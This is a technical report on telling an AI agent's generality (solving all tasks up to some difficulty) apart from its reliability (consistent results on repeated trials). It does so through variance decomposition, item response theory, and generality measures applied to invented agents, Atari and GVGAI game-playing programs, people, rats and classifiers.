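# Separating generality from reliability when AI agents are tested on tasks of different difficulty

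## Three agents with the same score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, by software that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader that marks each attempt. They usually publish the average success rate, which reflects two properties. *Generality* is the degree to which an agent solves all tasks up to some difficulty, rather than a scattered selection. *Reliability* is the degree to which it gets the same result when it repeats the same task. An agent with an average success rate of 50% may be fully general and reliable, reliable but not general, or neither.

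Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails at random. Predictable failures can in turn depend on either the difficulty of the tasks or their subject matter, so there are three kinds of agent to distinguish.

### Tasks, trials and difficulty

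A *trial* is one attempt by an agent at one task, which the grader scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Language models generate text partly at random, so two trials of the same task can take different routes and get different scores. The *success probability* of task $t$, written $p_t$, is the share of trials the agent would pass if it repeated the task indefinitely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each trial as a flip of a weighted coin that lands on "pass" with probability $p_t$. For a fixed task, agent and grader, $p_t$ stays the same across trials even though the outcomes vary. It can't be observed directly, only estimated. An agent that passes six of eight trials has an estimated success probability of 0.75, but the true value could easily be 0.6 or 0.9.

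*Difficulty* is a number that the testers assign to each task before they score the agent. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intrinsic difficulty, which comes from the task itself (such as the number of scents a rat has to remember), from extrinsic difficulty, which comes from other agents' results. METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI agents are, measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs for the task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

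This difficulty scale must not depend on the tested agent's own results. If a tester ranked tasks by how often that agent failed them, every failure would be at the hard end, and any agent with stable results would appear to solve all the easier tasks and none of the harder ones.

Once each task has a difficulty, a tester can plot an agent's average performance at each difficulty. This plot, called the *agent characteristic curve*, usually falls as difficulty increases. For a perfectly general agent, it is a single step, with full marks up to some difficulty and zero beyond it.

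### The example

The three agents below are invented. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty, and each agent runs every task 8 times, for 320 trials per agent. Eight runs per task is realistic. METR launches 6 for its current measurements, and *METR Time Horizons*, a data page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives around 8.

- Agent A passes every trial of the 20 tasks at levels 1 and 2 and fails every trial at levels 3 and 4.
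- Agent B always passes five of the ten tasks at each level and always fails the other five.
- Agent C has a success probability of 0.5 on every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

All three agents have a mean performance of 0.5. C's measured score would vary slightly, because the mean of 320 coin flips has a standard error of 0.028, so the calculations below use its true probabilities. A's characteristic curve is a step. B and C both have a flat curve at 0.5, so the curve alone cannot distinguish them.

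### Why the pooled variance adds nothing

If the mean is the same, the obvious next statistic is the variance. For pass/fail results it turns out to be useless. Let $X$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, $X^2 = X$, and

$$\text{Var}(X) = E[X^2] - E[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If we pick one of the 40 tasks at random and run it once, A, B and C each have a 0.5 chance of passing, so the variance is 0.25 for each agent. Pooling all 320 results gives the same variance, because the variance of a set of ones and zeros depends only on the share of ones. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives this as one reason why the standard models for binary test results have no separate parameter for an agent's dispersion. When scores allow partial credit, the variance can differ between agents with equal means.

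Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example close to Agents A and B. Two agents each solve a share of 0.625 of 24 pass/fail items, so the binary variance is about 0.234 for both. One is consistently good on easy items and falls off sharply on harder ones. The other is equally patchy at every difficulty because it never solves an item from one of four subject domains. Averaging the items in groups of four before taking the variance separates the agents, giving 0.203 for the first and 0.016 for the second. But the less general agent now has the lower variance, and a different grouping would have given different figures.

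### Splitting the 0.25 into three parts

The three agents have the same total variance, but it is made up of different amounts from two sources. The law of total variance separates them. When a set of numbers is sorted into groups, the overall variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. This follows because each number's deviation from the overall average is the sum of its deviation from its group average and that group average's deviation from the overall average. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the numbers gives the law, since deviations from a group's own average sum to zero and the cross term drops out. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives the full proof. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the law to language models, dividing the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and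 a part due to varying scores on the same question.

The example needs the law twice. Grouping the trials by task gives

$$\text{Var}(X) = E[p_t(1-p_t)] + \text{Var}(p_t).$$

The last term still mixes easy and hard tasks. Let $m_h$ be the average success probability at difficulty level $h$, and group the tasks by level:

$$\text{Var}(p_t) = \text{Var}(m_h) + E_h[\text{Var}(p_t \mid h)].$$

Putting the two together,

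$$\text{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(m_h)}_{\text{between levels}} + \underbrace{E_h[\text{Var}(p_t \mid h)]}_{\text{task scatter}} + \underbrace{E[p_t(1-p_t)]}_{\text{instability}}.$$

*Task scatter* is how much an agent's success probability differs between tasks of equal difficulty. *Instability*, the opposite of reliability, is how much the outcome varies between trials of the same task.

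Agent A's level averages are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance between levels is 0.5² = 0.25, which is the total variance. Agent B averages 0.5 at every level, so it has no variance between levels, but within each level its success probabilities are five ones and five zeros, which have a variance of 0.25. Agent C has a success probability of 0.5 on every task, so each task contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of instability.

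| Agent | Pass rate at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Between levels | Task scatter | Instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Separating generality from reliability requires difficulty values and repeated trials, which a score alone doesn't provide. Without difficulty values, A and B look alike because each always passes 20 tasks and always fails 20. B and C look alike without repeated trials, since each passes some tasks and fails others at every difficulty level.

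The column for variation between levels doesn't show whether an agent does better on easy tasks or hard ones. An agent that solved only the harder half of the tasks would also get 0.25 there, and nobody would want to call it general. Interpreting the variance also requires checking whether the curve rises or falls as difficulty increases.

Real agents mix these patterns. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If we treat that range as one difficulty level and assume a success probability of 0.5 for the "sometimes" tasks (METR doesn't give one), task scatter is about 0.17 and instability about 0.08. This agent would therefore be a mixture of B and C in a ratio of roughly 2 to 1.

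The proportions vary a lot between benchmarks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent ran 150 tasks 8 times each and passed 68% of the runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Only the other 45 had mixed results, so variation between runs of the same task can account for at most about a third of the variance. Most of the variance is therefore between tasks, but the counts don't show whether it follows difficulty or subject. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found the reverse for voice agents. Across 213 scenarios with five trials each, variation between trials exceeded variation between scenarios on all nine metrics, though several metrics were near their ceiling in most scenarios, which left little room for scenarios to differ.

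### Measurement noise

All of this concerns the true success probabilities, which testers can only estimate. *Measurement noise* is error in the estimate, not a property of the agent. It doesn't get its own column in the table because it can affect any of the existing columns. Running more trials reduces the noise but doesn't make Agent C any more stable.

The simplest source of error is having too few trials. With 8 trials per task, C will pass some tasks six times and others three times by luck. Putting these observed pass rates straight into the formula would give, on average, about 0.219 of instability, 0.028 of task scatter and 0.002 between levels, although the true values of the last two are zero. Multiplying the instability estimate by 8/7 corrects the error in that term. With a single trial per task, every observed pass rate is 0 or 1, and all of C's instability is counted as differences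 between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that an agent that fails every observed trial of a task may still have some chance of solving it.

Testing on too few tasks is a separate problem, and repeating the same tasks does not fix it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two deterministic models that answer 100 true/false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. A new set of 100 questions would shift either count by about 5 (one standard deviation), so the lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

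Graders also make mistakes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-ran a benchmark's own grading code on agents' saved output and found recorded passes that the code now scored at zero. If a grader flipped some of Agent A's results at random, A would seem unstable, whereas if it misgraded the same few tasks every time, A would seem to have task scatter. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own method, observes that if faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, the test cannot show that any model succeeds 99% of the time.

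The last source is wrong difficulty values. METR (2026) revised the human time estimates of 26 tasks when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. Suppose Agent A's testers had mislabeled two level-2 tasks as level 3 and two level-3 tasks as level 2. Its pass rates would be 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the split would become 0.17 between levels and 0.08 task scatter. A would look about one-third like B, even though the agent itself had not changed.

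### What a user can do with each agent

Someone who knows that an agent is like A can give it the easy tasks and keep the harder ones. They only need to check how hard each new task is.

Difficulty doesn't predict which tasks B will solve, so the user has to find out what kinds of task it can do. Perhaps every task it solves involves code and every task it fails involves spreadsheets. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare a calculator that can only multiply even numbers with an ordinary one that fails when numbers have too many digits for it. We'd call the ordinary one general and the other one odd. If the user spots the pattern, B is as predictable as A. If not, the user can't predict B's result on a new task, although its result on a task it has already tried is certain. The kind of task can matter a good deal in practice. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration,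 the finer groupings of tasks accounted for a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores, more than the broad categories did, although some of that may reflect differences in difficulty between the groups.

C's failures don't depend on a task's difficulty or kind, but C is the only one of the three that benefits from retrying. Its chance of at least one success on a task is 75% with two independent attempts, 87.5% with three, and 97% with five. A and B still solve only half their tasks however many times they try. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise interprets a wide gap between success in one attempt and success in several as a sign that an agent could solve many tasks but needs more than one attempt. Retries only help if somebody can recognise the successful attempt, by running a test or checking the work. If a job requires getting the same task right five times in a row, C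 succeeds about 3% of the time, while A and B succeed on every task they can do.

### "Generality" and "reliability" in other hands

Researchers use both "generality" and "reliability" in several senses. METR uses "level of reliability" to mean a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, of which only consistency across repeated runs is close to the sense above. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) apply the word to evaluations, calling a leaderboard reliable if its ranking would hold with different tasks, benchmarks or surrounding software. The closest match is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which counts mixed outcomes on the same task as reliability failures and consistent failure as a lack of capability.

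This report uses "generality" as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do, to mean covering all of a benchmark's tasks up to some difficulty. An agent that can do only simple tasks may therefore be fully general. Elsewhere, the word often means breadth of subject matter, and in psychology the general factor of intelligence describes a population of test-takers rather than any one of them. "Noise" can also be confusing, because Wang's "prediction noise" is what the table above lists as instability.

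From here on, reliability means only that an agent gets the same result each time it tries the same task, not that it performs well. Agents A and B are both perfectly reliable, and so is an agent that always fails every task.

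## Atari and video-game agents: generality as reciprocal variance

In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed a formula for generality and tried it on programs that play video games. None of these programs was a language model. Most of the Atari players had learned by trial and error, and many entrants in the other benchmark, the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), planned their moves by looking ahead in a simulator. But the question was the same as for Agents A and B, namely whether a good average reflects generality. The journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020), gives the same formulas and results and adds fitted values for individual games.

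### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The formula grew out of item response theory, a set of models that exam designers use to predict whether a given test-taker will answer a given question correctly. In the version used for the games, the chance of a pass is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's *ability*, $b$ is the question's *difficulty* and $a$ is its *discrimination*. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and when they are equal the chance is 50%. Discrimination sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. If $a=1$, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and one a unit below passes 27% of the time. If $a=5$, the figures are 99% and 1%, so the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers almost perfectly. If $a$ is negative, stronger test-takers do worse. Some versions add a chance of guessing correctly,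 which the authors left out because random play rarely succeeds in a video game.

These numbers have to be estimated from the test results. The fitting software starts with a rough guess at each program's ability, such as the number of games it passed, and finds the difficulties and discriminations that best fit the results. It then uses those to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

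The fitted model gives each task two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but gives each agent only one, ability. The paper adds a second number for agents as a counterpart to discrimination. Discrimination measures how steeply success on a task rises with ability, so its counterpart should measure how steeply an agent's success falls with difficulty. This is the steepness of the agent characteristic curve, which is infinite for a perfectly general agent. The fitted model can't supply this number because, if all tasks have similar discrimination, it gives every agent a curve of the same shape, shifted left or right by ability. The paper therefore uses the measured scores instead.

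### Two formulas

Their starting point ignores difficulty. *Regularity* is the reciprocal of the variance of an agent's scores over all tasks:

$$\text{regularity} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(R_t-\bar R)^2$$

Here $R_t$ is the score on task $t$ and $\bar R$ is the average over all $n$ tasks. An agent is regular if it does about equally well on every task. But failing hard tasks lowers regularity just as much as failing tasks scattered across difficulty levels, so Agents A and B both score 4.

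Generality uses the variance within each difficulty level instead:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sigma_h^2}$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the agent's scores on tasks of difficulty $h$. Because each level's variance is taken around that level's own average, a drop from one level to the next adds nothing to the sum. Agent A has no variance within any level, so its generality is infinite.

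For an agent with an S-shaped curve, $\gamma$ turns out to be exactly the steepness the authors were after, although they don't spell this out. Suppose the agent's chance of passing a task of difficulty $h$ is $P = 1/(1+e^{-a(\theta-h)})$. With one attempt per task, the variance at that difficulty is $P(1-P)$, and the slope of the curve there is $-aP(1-P)$. For continuous difficulties an integral replaces the sum. The curve falls by 1 in total from the easiest tasks to the hardest, so

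$$\int P(1-P)\,dh = \frac{1}{a}\int\left(-\frac{dP}{dh}\right)dh = \frac{1}{a}, \qquad \gamma = a.$$

The agent's ability has dropped out, which is what we want from a measure of generality.

Real benchmarks have too few tasks to integrate over difficulty, so testers group tasks into bins by difficulty. With a single bin, generality is the same as regularity. The paper recommends as many bins as the data allow, but each bin needs enough tasks for a stable variance, since a bin with only one task has zero variance for any agent.

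The choice of bins also changes the scores directly. Since the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, Agent B scores 4 with one bin, 2 with two and 1 with four. The boundaries matter too, because merging levels 2 and 3 into one bin would lower A's score from infinity to 4. Scores are therefore only comparable between agents tested with the same bins.

### The games

The Atari data come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. They consist of published results for about 40 techniques from about a dozen papers, all covering the same 49 games. They exclude near-duplicate results and programs that could look ahead in a simulator, since a human player can't. The GVGAI data cover the 23 programs, or controllers, entered in the 2015 competition. Each controller played 49 games at 5 levels with 5 attempts per level, which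 makes 28,175 trials in all.

Points in different games aren't comparable, because 10,000 may be a poor score in one game and 50 a good score in another. Atari scores were therefore put on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. GVGAI trials end in a win or a loss, so the results of the five attempts were averaged. The results of both benchmarks were then standardised and mapped to the range 0 to 1. The item response model needed a pass or fail for each game. A pass meant at least matching the human score on Atari, or winning at least three of five attempts in GVGAI.

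The model can't estimate the difficulty of a game that every program passes or every program fails. No program reached human level on seven of the Atari games, including *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and every program did on *Krull*. Dropping these eight games left 41. In GVGAI, the same exclusion left 154 of the 245 combinations of game and level. The generality scores therefore don't cover the games that were hardest for these programs.

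GVGAI's own level numbers are a poor measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, found a correlation of only −0.03 between level number and average performance in the same competition data. The levels changed the layout and the behaviour of other characters without making the games consistently harder.

The fitted difficulties also have problems. The abilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, yet the GVGAI difficulties run from −29.58 to 84.53. Two game levels, one from *catapults* and one from *iceandfire*, share the top value and have a discrimination of 0.04. With these values, the model gives an average controller a 3% chance of passing, which is about what we'd expect if one controller out of 23 had succeeded. The fitted curve is so flat that it reaches 50% only at an ability far beyond any real controller's. No fit was rejected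 as too poor, but 23 controllers is a small sample for estimating two parameters per game.

### Games that stronger programs played worse

Four Atari games had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker programs passed them more often than stronger ones did: *Venture* (−0.64), *Centipede* (−0.41), *Video Pinball* (−0.29) and *Tennis* (−0.13). So did six GVGAI game levels, with values from −0.19 for a level of *survivezombies* to −0.05 for one of *racebet2*. The paper suggests that a program could avoid heavy losses in *Tennis* by never serving, whereas earning points takes fairly elaborate play.

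They also call *Tennis* the most difficult of the Atari games because its fitted difficulty is 8.22. I think this is mistaken, since its discrimination is negative, which means the curve falls as ability rises.

The fitted values give a program of average ability a 74% chance of matching the human score at *Tennis*. Similarly, one level of *factorymanager* ranks as the third most difficult in GVGAI, with a difficulty of 20.9 and a discrimination of −0.15, but those values imply a pass rate of about 96%, or 22 of 23 controllers. Sorting such games into difficulty bins would put easy games among the hard ones.

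The authors left these games out when they plotted the agents' curves. This protects the difficulty scale but removes the clearest cases of strong programs failing where weak ones succeed, so the programs may look more general than they are. The authors warn of a similar risk in removing games with low discrimination. The filter left 37 Atari games, three short of the number needed for their stated minimum of four bins with ten games each, unless the bins overlapped.

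### What the measure showed

Many of the Atari techniques were variants of the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the future score each move will bring. Two variants that learned more often from selected past experiences had similar average scores and abilities, but one was more regular, with a variance of only 0.05.

Agents with high generality did not always have high regularity. On Atari, DDQN Rank, a deep Q-network variant, had high generality and low regularity, so its uneven results largely followed difficulty. In GVGAI, the same was true of AIJim, which used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. NovTea, a planning program tuned for the competition, had high regularity but medium to low generality. The authors think this fits the programs' designs, since tree search works well across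 related domains. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and for only two controllers.

Across all programs, regularity and generality had a correlation of 0.62 on Atari and 0.40 in GVGAI. More able programs were less regular (correlations of −0.68 and −0.84). Ability had almost no correlation with generality (−0.16 and −0.03), which the paper presents as reassuring because it suggests that progress on these benchmarks had not come at the expense of generality.

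There are two reasons for caution. With 23 controllers, a measured correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.39. The comparison also used the slope of each program's measured curve at an average score of 0.5 as a stand-in for $\gamma$, and the two can disagree completely. An agent that gets half marks on every task has a slope of zero, the lowest generality by that measure, but its $\gamma$ is infinite.

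In 2019, Hernández-Orallo measured how strongly success at one task correlated with success at another across the 23 GVGAI controllers. The average correlation was just 0.106, and he concluded that the best controllers were not really general-purpose game players.

### The three agents, and the effect of repeated trials

With four difficulty levels and one trial per task, Agent A has an infinite $\gamma$. Agent B passes half the tasks at each level, so each level has a variance of 0.25, the variances sum to 1 and $\gamma$ is 1. Agent C passes about half the tasks at each level by luck, so its $\gamma$ is also about 1. These results are sensible, but they don't separate B from C.

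Now suppose the testers run each task $K$ times and use the pass rate as the score, as the authors did with five attempts in GVGAI. A and B always get the same result on the same task, so their scores don't change. C's pass rates move closer to 0.5 as the number of trials grows. The variance of a pass rate over $K$ trials is $p(1-p)/K$, which for C is $0.25/K$. Over four levels the expected sum is $1/K$, and its reciprocal is $K$. In general, if $S$ is an agent's task scatter and $I$ its instability,

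$$\gamma \approx \frac{1}{H\,(S + I/K)}.$$

| Agent | One trial | Pass rates, 8 trials | Pass rates, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | about 1 | about 8 | about 100 |

With only ten tasks per level, C's scores would typically be 10 to 20% higher than this. Standardising against other agents, as the paper did, would also change the numbers. But a coin-flipper still looks more general the more often it is run.

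Subtracting the trial noise stops C's score from growing with $K$, but makes it unstable and sometimes negative. For each task, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)/K$, where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the variance at each level leaves B's score at 1, because B has no trial noise. For C, it removes all of the expected variance and leaves zero, so the score has no finite value to converge to. In practice the remainder would fall slightly above or below zero. With 8 trials per task, roughly two runs in three would give C a score above 30 or below −30, and a negative generality has no meaning.

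The subtraction correctly recovers the variance of the true success probabilities. But C has no task scatter, so a measure based on scatter alone gives it the same score as A. Using the individual passes and failures instead of averaging them would keep C at about 1 for any number of trials, but then C ties with B again. Testers with repeated trials can report both the individual-trial score and the pass-rate score. A scores infinity on both, B scores 1 on both, and C scores about 1 on individual trials and about $K$ on pass rates.

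### Limits of the formula

The paper's own examples show the same problem as C's high score. One is an invented agent that scores exactly 0.5 on every task, and its regularity is infinite, like that of an agent that is always right or always wrong. Dividing the tasks by difficulty doesn't help, because a constant score has no variance within any level either.

Like the variance between levels, the formula ignores the order of the levels, so an agent that passed only the hard tasks would have infinite generality. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) offers a way to detect such agents. It reverses the roles in the model, treating algorithms as the exam questions and datasets as the test-takers. Each algorithm then has its own discrimination, which is negative if the algorithm does better on harder problems. The paper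 also derives a measure called consistency, which is high when an algorithm gives similar results whatever the difficulty, so Agent A's sharp drop from passing to failing would lower its consistency.

Even among agents with a proper step, $\gamma$ doesn't measure how much they can do. The paper gives the example of two agents, one perfect up to difficulty 5 and the other up to difficulty 2. Both score infinity, although the first solves everything the second does and more. Generality is therefore meant to be read alongside ability.

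The hardest limitation to work around is that a task's difficulty is estimated from the results of the other agents tested. Suppose most of the programs in the pool shared Agent B's weakness with spreadsheets. They would fail the spreadsheet tasks, the model would assign those tasks a high difficulty, and B would appear to fail only hard tasks. B's generality would rise towards infinity even though B had not changed. This is a concern for the Atari data, where many of the techniques were variants of one method.

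The choice of tasks can also distort the scores. The paper warns against including many small variations of the same problem, since an agent can specialise in that cluster. GVGAI's five levels per game may be such variations, although some levels required different approaches.

To make the scores depend less on the pool, the paper suggests including reference agents whose ability testers can adjust in a known way, such as a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and usually improves as more are added. A more thorough solution is to derive difficulty from the tasks themselves. Difficulties estimated from a pool of agents also can't anticipate how hard an unsolved task is, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) points out. The seven Atari games that the model could not place are an example. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already moved to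 measures of generality and capability that don't depend on which other agents are tested.

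## Mazes, letter series and classifiers: generality as reciprocal spread

The measures that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2021 depend only on an agent's characteristic curve, so the researchers could apply the same two formulas to people, rats, orangutans, chess programs and flower classifiers.

They gave up the plain variance of an agent's scores because it does not account for difficulty and depends on how testers group the items. It also counts a score of 0.75 on one task as equal to 0.75 on another, which is rarely justified.

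The slope of the curve doesn't work as a measure of generality because real curves aren't always smooth. For example, repdiff, a program that continues letter series using arithmetic progressions, has a curve that zigzags, so it has no single slope to compare with a person's. Testers could fit a smooth curve first, but the fit might be poor. Correlating success with difficulty doesn't work either. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, an early report on the same measure, notes that a perfect step has a correlation of only −0.866, whereas a curve that declines in a straight line would reach −1.

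### Capability, spread and generality

Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's average performance on tasks of difficulty $h$, between 0 and 1. *Capability* is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

An agent that passes every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond it has a capability of 2. Unlike mean performance, capability gives each stretch of difficulty the same weight however many tasks it contains. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation agent that succeeds in half of 100 trials. If the testers added 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passed them all, its success rate would rise to 95%, but its capability would stay the same if it could already do tasks that easy.

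The next quantity is the first moment of the curve, which weights each success by its difficulty:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing $M$ by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For a perfect step this average is half the capability, so $M = \Psi^2/2$. No curve with the same area can have a smaller $M$, because performance can't exceed 1 and the step already has all its successes at the easy end. Any excess over $\Psi^2/2$ therefore shows how far the agent departs from a step. *Spread* is the square root of twice that excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

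$$S = \sqrt{2M-\Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

For the three invented agents, let level 1 cover difficulties 0 to 1, level 2 cover 1 to 2, and so on up to level 4. Agent A's curve is 1 from 0 to 2, so $\Psi = 2$, $M = 2$ and $S = \sqrt{4-4} = 0$. Agents B and C both have a curve of 0.5 from 0 to 4, so $\Psi = 2$, $M = 4$ and $S = \sqrt{8-4} = 2$. The table adds an agent that passes only the harder half of the tasks.

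| Agent | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | ∞ |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Passes only levels 3 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

Unlike the reciprocal variance that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed, this measure doesn't give infinite generality to an agent that passes only hard tasks, or to one that scores exactly 0.5 on everything. C's score also no longer rises with the number of trials. But B and C now tie, no matter how many times they repeat the tasks, because their curves are identical.

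In practice, testers have average scores at a handful of difficulties and join them with straight lines, so even a perfect agent has a finite $\Gamma$. If we plot A's four averages at the middle of each level, its curve falls between difficulties 1.5 and 2.5, giving a spread of 0.29 and a generality of 3.5. Hernández-Orallo reports a generality of 17.32 for two invented agents that he describes as maximally general, which is what points 0.2 apart would produce. Very high values of $\Gamma$ therefore depend more on how finely the testers graded difficulty than on the agent.

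### The normalised version

$\Gamma$ depends on the units of difficulty, so the authors needed another version to compare different tests. If difficulties run from 0 to $q$, a flat curve has a squared spread of $\Psi(q-\Psi)$. The worst possible curve, a step up instead of down, has twice that. They define normalised generality as

$$\gamma = -\sqrt{\frac{S^2-S^2_{\text{flat}}}{S^2_{\text{max}}-S^2_{\text{flat}}}}$$

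and state that it is +1 for a perfect step, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for the worst case.

The printed formula can't produce those values. Any agent that is more general than a flat curve has $S^2 < S^2_{\text{flat}}$, which puts a negative number under the root. And where the root does exist, the minus sign in front makes $\gamma$ zero or negative. There are two simple repairs. Write

$$R = 1-\frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}.$$

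Either $\gamma$ is $R$ itself, or it is the square root of $|R|$ with the sign of $R$. Both definitions give +1, 0 and −1 in the right places, but they differ in between. An agent at $\gamma = 0.31$ has a squared spread about 10% below that of a flat curve if $\gamma$ is the signed root, and 31% below if $\gamma$ is $R$.

The normalised version is also less sensitive to small changes near the top of the scale. In the earlier example of wrong difficulty values, two swapped pairs of tasks changed A's pass rates to 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. This would lower A's $\Gamma$ from infinity to 1.6, but its $\gamma$ only from 1 to 0.95, or to 0.9 without the root.

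### Where generality and reliability become the same number

Suppose an agent draws a new cut-off $T$ before every trial and passes if the task's difficulty is below it. Its success rate at difficulty $h$ is then the probability that $T > h$. For such an agent the average cut-off is $\Psi$ and the average of $T^2$ is $2M$, so

$$S^2 = 2M-\Psi^2 = E[T^2]-E[T]^2 = \text{Var}(T).$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the cut-off. C's curve, for instance, matches a cut-off that is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove the result for cut-offs that follow a normal distribution, but it holds for any curve that never rises.

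Psychologists already called the reciprocal of this standard deviation *person reliability*. Lumsden modelled test-takers whose ability fluctuates during a test, and later work on such models defines their reliability as $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the fluctuation. For such a person, reliability equals $\Gamma$. Hernández-Orallo points out this equivalence in order to reject it as an interpretation of generality, because an agent whose ability does not fluctuate can still have a flat curve, as B does.

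His 2018 version therefore removes instability before computing the curve. It replaces the agent's expected success on each task with 1 if that success reaches a threshold, and with 0 otherwise. With his example threshold of 70%, B's curve stays at 0.5, because B always passes half the tasks. C never has a 70% chance of success, so its curve is zero everywhere and its capability is zero. If the threshold were 50%, C would count as solving every task, with a capability of 4 and no spread.

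The threshold does separate B from C, but C's capability jumps from zero to the maximum depending on where the testers set the threshold. They also need many trials to find out on which tasks an agent's success rate reaches it. With 8 trials per task, C would by luck pass at least six trials on about 14% of tasks, enough to give it an apparent generality of about 0.7. The 2021 definition averages performance without a threshold, so instability lowers an agent's generality just as task scatter does.

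### People, programs and rats

The table gives the 2021 results for most of the tests. A mean $\gamma$ near 0 means that success hardly depended on difficulty, and a mean near 1 means that most subjects' success curves were close to a step function.

| Test | Subjects | Difficulty from | Mean γ | Correlation of γ with Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
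| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour span | 10 rats | Number of scents | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Neighbouring flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | The same classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Other subjects' results | 0.83 | −0.17 |
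| GVGAI games | 23 AI systems | Other systems' results | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Other orangutans' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |

**Mazes.** Each person was given 23 mazes and had to find a route through each lattice that collected as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depends on its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. Capability and generality were almost unrelated. About 13% of people had negative generality, meaning that they did better on hard mazes than on easy ones. Some of them may have followed a strategy suited to certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest gain or keeping to the middle.

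Some may have been unlucky, because 23 results are too few to estimate one person's curve precisely. If a coin flip decided whether someone passed each of 23 evenly spaced mazes, their true $\gamma$ would be 0, but their measured $\gamma$ would typically be around 0.4 above or below that if the formula uses the signed root, or 0.16 if it doesn't. The average over 496 people is much less noisy than any one person's score.

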